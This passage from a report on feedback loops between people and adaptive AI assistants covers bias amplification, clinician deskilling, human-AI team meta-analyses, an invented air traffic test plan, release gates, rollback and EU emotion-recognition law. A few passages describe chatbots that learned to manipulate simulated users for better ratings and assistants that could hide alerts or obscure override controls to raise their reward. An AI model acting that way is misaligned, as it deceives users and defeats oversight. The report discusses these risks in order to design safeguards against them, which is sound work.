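The model improves as long as people correct more errors than they add, and stops improving when H(q) equals q. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time might help people reach 80%, and its successor might help them reach 84%. But if people accept whatever the model suggests, the next model learns nothing new. If each model also loses two percentage points through imperfect imitation, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% in five rounds. The paper gives conditions under which the process settles at a stable point close to the truth, and conditions under which it spirals down and away from it. The researchers tested the theory by giving people predictions of different quality to help them solve knapsack problems, in which they choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit.

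Biases can grow in the same way. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and their answers leaned slightly towards "sad". An algorithm trained on these answers leaned further that way. Other people who then worked with the algorithm became more biased. The effect was larger than when people interacted with other people, and participants underestimated how much the AI influenced them. An accurate AI improved people's judgements.

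In that experiment, people and AI learned one after the other. The researchers trained the algorithm on one group's answers, then left it unchanged while it influenced another group. If a company retrained the algorithm on the second group's answers, the bias could grow again, though the experiment doesn't establish by how much. This could happen even if nobody designed the assistant to change its users or rewarded it for doing so. The chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users, by contrast, were rewarded with better ratings.

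### Whether skills fade

In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced the software in late 2021, and doctors then used it for only some examinations.

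Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

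Doctors may have become less attentive without the software. In an earlier study, doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they used AI, and that habit could persist when the AI is off. But the Polish study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed in unrecorded ways. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which strongly affects how many they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

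If the fall is real, it also makes it harder to measure how much AI helps. Suppose doctors using AI find adenomas in 30% of patients. The AI seems to add eight percentage points if their unaided rate has dropped to 22%, but only two compared with the original 28%. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether a drop in unaided detection has made AI look better in some trials. Zhou considers the idea hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

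*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A larger trial in Norway did not find deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

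| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, their results did not differ significantly from those at the start, once adjusted for the patients they saw. They had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill. Experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. Of the 13 doctors, six ended with a lower detection rate than they started with, five with a higher one and two with about the same, roughly what chance would produce.

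The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the same weeks, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed. On this view, the Polish doctors still knew how to find adenomas but had got out of the habit of looking as carefully. This would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its AI, but less so for one that uses it every day and has to manage without it when it fails.

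The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Others had gained up to two years of general experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the 95% range for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This rules out a fall as large as the Polish study's best estimate of 31%, but not a smaller one. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth.

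The evidence that people change for the worse comes from AI that was not adapting to them at the time. The colonoscopy programs were standard products that did not adapt to the doctors using them. Fügener's AI was also fixed, and Glickman and Sharot's did not change after it had learned from the first group.

Adaptive help could reduce a person's loss of skill or make it worse. An assistant could leave some cases to the person for practice, and Buçinca and colleagues tried to train a policy with human learning as its goal. But a system that gives each case to whoever is more likely to be right may make the loss worse. Suppose a doctor reads one kind of scan correctly 82% of the time and the software 80%, so the doctor gets those scans. After a long holiday she returns at 78%, and the system starts to send them all to the software, so she gets no practice to help her recover the four points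 she lost.

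## How can a feedback loop be tested and kept under control?

Testing a feedback loop takes months of follow-up and several comparison groups. A trial that ended after one afternoon would miss the four points that the doctor lost over a long holiday, and comparing only work with and without the assistant could not show whether adapting helped. Each update also needs its own checks, because a loop that keeps learning soon differs from the version in the trial.

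### A test plan for the air traffic assistant

Suppose a company's assistant warns air traffic controllers of developing conflicts between aircraft and hides minor alerts when a controller's workload index rises. The company can test it by running the same traffic under five conditions in a simulator, where a missed conflict harms nobody. The scores in this table are invented.

| Condition | Conflicts spotted, out of 100 | What a comparison with adaptive help shows |
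|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 80 | Whether the assistant helps at all |
| Software alone | 88 | Whether the pair does better than the software |
| Minor alerts always hidden | 86 | Whether adapting is better than constant help |
| Minor alerts hidden at another controller's times | 83 | Whether help has to match this controller's workload |
| Adaptive help | 87 | – |

Adaptive help gains only one conflict over constant help, and the software does better by itself. The company could still advertise a gain of seven conflicts over the controller alone and four over the yoked group if it reported only those comparisons. Beating the yoked group is a fairly easy test, since badly timed help can do harm.

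Two further conditions would be worth the money. In one, the assistant would hide minor alerts whenever the sector held more than, say, twelve aircraft, which would show whether controllers need to wear sensors. In the other, the assistant would stop learning after the first week, which would separate the benefit of its later updates from the effect of the controllers' own practice.

Small differences need large trials. If every controller works under both of the conditions being compared, the number of controllers needed is roughly

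n = 8s² / d²

where d is the true average difference and s is the standard deviation of that difference between controllers. This gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If s is 6, the company needs fewer than ten controllers to detect a gain of seven conflicts, but almost 290 to detect a gain of one. An experiment with a dozen people can therefore show that an assistant helps and still leave open whether it should adapt.

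The company should also choose its main measure before it sees any results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues) reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. With twenty independent measures, an assistant that has no effect still has a 64% chance of showing at least one significant difference at the 5% level.

### Who gains and what lasts

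An average can hide opposite effects. If 30% of controllers are trainees who spot ten more conflicts when they use the assistant, and the rest are experts who spot two fewer, the average still rises by 1.6. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that averaging over all its participants hid the difference between people who were initially more accurate than the AI and people who were less accurate. In *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, all groups of clinicians improved with AI, but dermatologists improved least and non-specialists most.

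The company should sort controllers into skill groups using a separate test before the trial. If it used the trial's baseline session, people who were merely unlucky that day would be put in the weak group and would then seem to benefit from the assistant even if it had no effect.

To detect skill loss, researchers need to test the controllers without the assistant before the trial, straight after it, and again some months later. A comparison group that works normally without the assistant over the same months shows how much skills would have changed anyway. At least one session should include an unannounced failure of the assistant. The National Academies report describes measuring how long people take to recover when automation stops working. That recovery time matters a great deal for a controller who has not seen a minor alert for an hour.

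Some outcomes take even longer to observe. Aircraft rarely come too close, so even a large trial may record no such event. The company would have to use the smallest distance between aircraft as a proxy and keep following incident reports after release. Real workplaces also have problems that simulators leave out. The National Academies report describes software that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand.

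### The better of the two alone

Many trials compare assisted people only with unassisted people, and not with the AI working alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that this is too easy a test when the AI is the stronger partner, because people can improve just by accepting whatever it recommends. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), shows how much the missing comparison can matter. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% and doctors without it had 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

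The best-known evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the meta-analysis of 106 experiments that reviewers of adaptive assistants usually cite. To combine results on different scales, they divided each difference by its standard deviation:

g = (average of the pair − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. Compared with people alone, the pairs scored 0.64 higher. Compared with whichever partner was better alone, they scored 0.23 lower, with a 95% range from 0.07 to 0.39 lower. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, that means beating the person by about six points and losing to the better partner by about two.

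The result depended strongly on which partner was better. The pair beat both partners by 0.46 when people alone did better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI alone did better. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The AI was right 73% of the time in both of these tasks. People were right 55% of the time on the hotel reviews, and the two together 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

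Liu and colleagues' 2025 analysis of 52 clinical studies supports the same conclusion, though later papers describe its findings differently. According to Moghaddam and Alipour, it found that clinicians and AI working together essentially never did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports more mildly that they did so "less often than expected". Both papers report that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output while making their own assessment than when they did one after the other. Moghaddam and Alipour add that senior clinicians gained almost nothing from AI advice that came after their own assessment, which is the order the law tends to favour.

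Both analyses are limited by the age of the AI they cover. The 106 experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most tested programs that choose among fixed options. Today's models are far stronger, which could make their assistance more useful. But they also outperform their users more often, and pairs did worst when the AI was better than the person at the task.

The newest evidence, a meta-analysis based on 420 papers, shows much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published it in *AutoAnalysis* in October and included only experiments with generative AI. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better partner. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the ranges overlap, so it may not have grown. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, because the experiments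 that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A bigger weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed studies, and because peer review takes time, it probably covers few of the models people use now. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone, and described the evidence as highly uncertain.

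A company may still need to keep a person involved when the software scores higher alone. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) tested annotators on work too important to leave to an AI. The paper treats people working alone as the relevant comparison. They scored 94.5%, while the two groups with AI assistance scored 96.9% and 96.8%. The assisted groups also beat the AI alone. An air traffic service similarly needs a controller who is responsible and can take over in an emergency. But it should still measure the software alone, because if the controller and software together score lower, they are wasting some of the software's accuracy. Controllers might be rejecting good warnings, for example, which better explanations or a different division of work could change.

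### A proposal to evaluate people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI developers measure the wrong thing. Most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, which encourages developers to build replacements for people and gives them little reason to improve skills such as asking a useful question or helping somebody learn.

As a first step, Kulveit and colleagues propose a test with real problems from open-source software projects. The test would compare developers working alone, an AI working alone, developers working with an AI in real time, and developers receiving results from an AI that works separately. Researchers would measure the problems solved, the quality of the code, the time taken, and whether people accepted good suggestions and overrode bad ones. Each developer would also solve a separate set of problems without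 help before and after the session, to show whether they had learned anything.

This would be a better test than most, but it has no group with fixed or randomly timed help, so it could not show whether an assistant should adapt. People also differ in how well they work with AI, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an important source of confusion and want researchers to measure first.

To limit the expense, they propose three tiers of testing: cheap automatic benchmarks for every version of a model, simulated users for promising designs, and real people when a system is close to release. They warn that simulated users probably show too little fatigue, emotion and bias. This is a serious limitation for an assistant meant to respond to fatigue, so simulated controllers could screen out bad designs but could not show that a good one works.

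### Checking an update before release

An assistant that passes such a trial can still get worse when it learns. Moghaddam and Alipour found that researchers who propose ways for assistants to adapt rarely specify how to check, deploy or withdraw an update.

One safeguard is to keep some signals out of training. Suppose the air traffic assistant learns from how often controllers bring back hidden alerts. Each week, experts could inspect a random sample of hidden alerts and record how many should have stayed on the screen. If controllers bring back fewer alerts while the experts find more mistakes, the assistant has probably learned to hide things that controllers don't notice are missing. The experts' findings must stay out of the reward. Even then, the findings can lose their value if engineers keep adjusting an update until it passes the experts' check, because the engineers are then optimizing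 against the check by hand. Using new cases for each check makes this harder.

Kulveit and colleagues also point out that developers should establish what a signal from the logs measures before they optimize it. The company could ask controllers why they brought back each of 200 alerts. If they brought back half of them by accident, the signal isn't ready for training.

In a shadow test, the new version runs on live traffic beside the old one, but nobody sees its decisions. If the two disagree about 300 of 10,000 alerts, experts need to examine only those 300. This can catch software crashes and dangerous choices at no risk to passengers, but it can't show how controllers would respond, because they never see the new display. For that reason, the National Academies report recommends testing with users before each software update, especially one that changes what people see or how the system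 behaves. Cursor's five-hour cycle is too short for user testing, but a control-room assistant doesn't need to change that often.

A release gate is a set of conditions that an update must meet, such as hiding no urgent alerts. OpenAI tightened its own gate after the GPT-4o incident. Gates are weakest against rare failures. If an update makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about

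3 / n

at the usual 95% level of confidence. An update that hides none of 1,000 urgent alerts could therefore still hide up to 0.3% of them, or 30 a month in a centre that gets 10,000. A fixed rule that urgent alerts always stay on the screen is much safer than a test of whether the assistant has learned to leave them there.

A gate should also require evidence that performance has not fallen by more than a stated amount. A finding of "no significant difference" is too weak, because a small test will give that result for almost any two versions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the 95% range for their odds of success relative to the AI's ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so they could have been much worse or much better.

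### Limits, alarms and rollback

Limits on how fast and how far the system can change protect against problems that a gate misses. The company might let the workload threshold move by at most two points a fortnight, and never more than ten points from the value tested in the trial. The fortnightly limit reduces the damage from a faulty sensor or a week of malicious feedback, and gives controllers time to learn what has changed. The overall limit stops small changes in one direction from adding up to a large one. Such limits also delay improvements, so they shouldn't apply when the company restores an earlier version.

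After release, an alarm can compare ratings with performance on the checks kept out of training:

gap = (R − R₀) / s_R − (P − P₀) / s_P

Here R is this week's average rating, R₀ is the average of R before the update, and s_R is R's usual variation from week to week. P, P₀ and s_P are the same for performance. Suppose ratings usually average 70 and vary by 2, while controllers usually spot 92 of 100 test conflicts, with a variation of 1.5. If ratings rise to 74 and conflicts spotted fall to 89, the gap is 4. An alarm set at 3 in either direction would go off by chance about once in 30 weeks, if the two measures normally vary independently and follow the bell curve.

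The alarm should start an investigation, because a gap is not always bad. For example, the prompts that led people to write better briefs also lowered their ratings of the AI. Heavy summer traffic could also cause a gap. If a few randomly chosen control rooms stay on the old version, the company can see whether the gap appears there too. The National Academies report also recommends keeping a record in which users and supervisors describe unusual system behaviour, which may reveal problems that no existing measure covers.

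Rollback means returning to an earlier version. A day-long rollback like OpenAI's would be far too slow in a control room, where a controller should be able to return to a plain display at once. The company also has to restore each controller's earlier profile, since the old software would otherwise keep using what the faulty version learned. It also needs to tell controllers about the rollback, because some will have adapted to the new version and will have to adjust again.

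### Letting the user overrule the assistant

The controller may notice a problem long before it appears in the company's statistics. A line on the screen such as "14 minor alerts hidden" shows that the assistant is active, and pressing it should bring the alerts back. The assistant should then keep them visible for a while. Otherwise it may hide them again 30 seconds later because the workload index is still high.

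Overriding the assistant fixes only the current screen, so a separate control should reset what it has learned about the person. The controller could then clear a wrong profile, such as one built during a week when they were ill. Without a reset, they might have to correct the same mistake many times before the profile changed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews in which clinicians described the ability to see the reason for a recommendation and override it as a safety feature they would not give up.

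These controls need protection from the learning system. If the reward rises when controllers override less often, the assistant could increase its reward by making the line about hidden alerts harder to notice. Designers should therefore fix the line's size and position so that the assistant can't change them.

### Monitoring people at work

A loop that adapts to workload also creates a minute-by-minute record of how somebody copes. An employee whose supervisor asks her to wear electrodes may not feel free to refuse. She has more of a choice if she can refuse and still get an assistant that works almost as well, such as one that responds to the number of aircraft. In Moghaddam and Alipour's imaginary factory, wearable sensors are optional, and there are no cameras because visitors have not agreed to be filmed.

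Using the data to appraise employees would damage the feedback loop as well as people's trust. A controller who thinks high readings could keep her from being promoted has good reason to report low effort or leave the sensor at home on a hard day. The assistant would then get its least reliable data from the people who most need help. To prevent this, an employer can process the signals on the controller's own workstation, delete them after the shift, and give managers no access. This protects controllers better than storing the data and promising not to look at it.

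Accuracy also differs between people, as it did with the webcam classifier. Suppose two groups of controllers are each overloaded 10% of the time, and a classifier detects 80% of overload in both. If its false-alarm rate is 5% for one group and 20% for the other, it will report overload 12.5% of the time in the first and 26% in the second. During a shift, these false alarms would deprive the second group of useful alerts. In an appraisal, its members would appear to be overloaded about twice as often as the first group, even though the true rates are the same.

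An employer can find such differences only by comparing groups, which may require sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives more companies that make or use AI systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary, and with safeguards.

### European law on inferring emotions

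The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that it binds both employers who use such systems and the companies that sell them. The law firm Steptoe notes that amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 did not suspend or delay the ban. The amendments did postpone the rules for many high-risk systems, including emotion recognition systems that the ban does not cover, to 2 December 2027.

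The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work applies to biometric data, which come from a person's body or behaviour, such as the face or voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under EU AI Act*), but it does cover emotions inferred from keystrokes (HRD, *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*). A writing assistant could therefore infer from the words of an email that an employee is angry without breaking the ban, but not from the way the employee types.

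The law classes fatigue as a physical state, like pain, and not as an emotion. A system that detects a pilot's or driver's fatigue to prevent accidents is therefore outside the ban and doesn't need the safety exception. But the guidelines treat monitoring employees for stress or burnout as general well-being monitoring, which the medical exception does not cover. A camera that detects drooping eyelids could serve either purpose, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects the two to be hard to distinguish.

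The law doesn't list mental workload as an emotion or a physical state, so the ban arguably doesn't cover an assistant that estimates only workload from EEG. It probably does apply if the assistant also infers frustration. It may also apply to estimating trust, because the guidelines treat attitudes as equivalent to emotions. Estimating trust from whether people accept suggestions would be legally safer than estimating it from their faces.

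The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property or preventing fraud. The employer must show an explicit need, limit the system to what is strictly necessary, and use the data only for that purpose. For example, an air traffic service that relied on the exception could not pass the recordings to the people who decide promotions.

Data protection law also applies, and regulators were using it against such systems before the AI Act existed. In 2022, the Hungarian authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the rules by using AI to analyse the emotions in customers' and employees' voices, and ordered it to stop. The authority wanted a separate assessment for employees because of their subordinate position. An assistant that measures only fatigue falls outside the ban on inferring emotions but still has to comply with data protection law.
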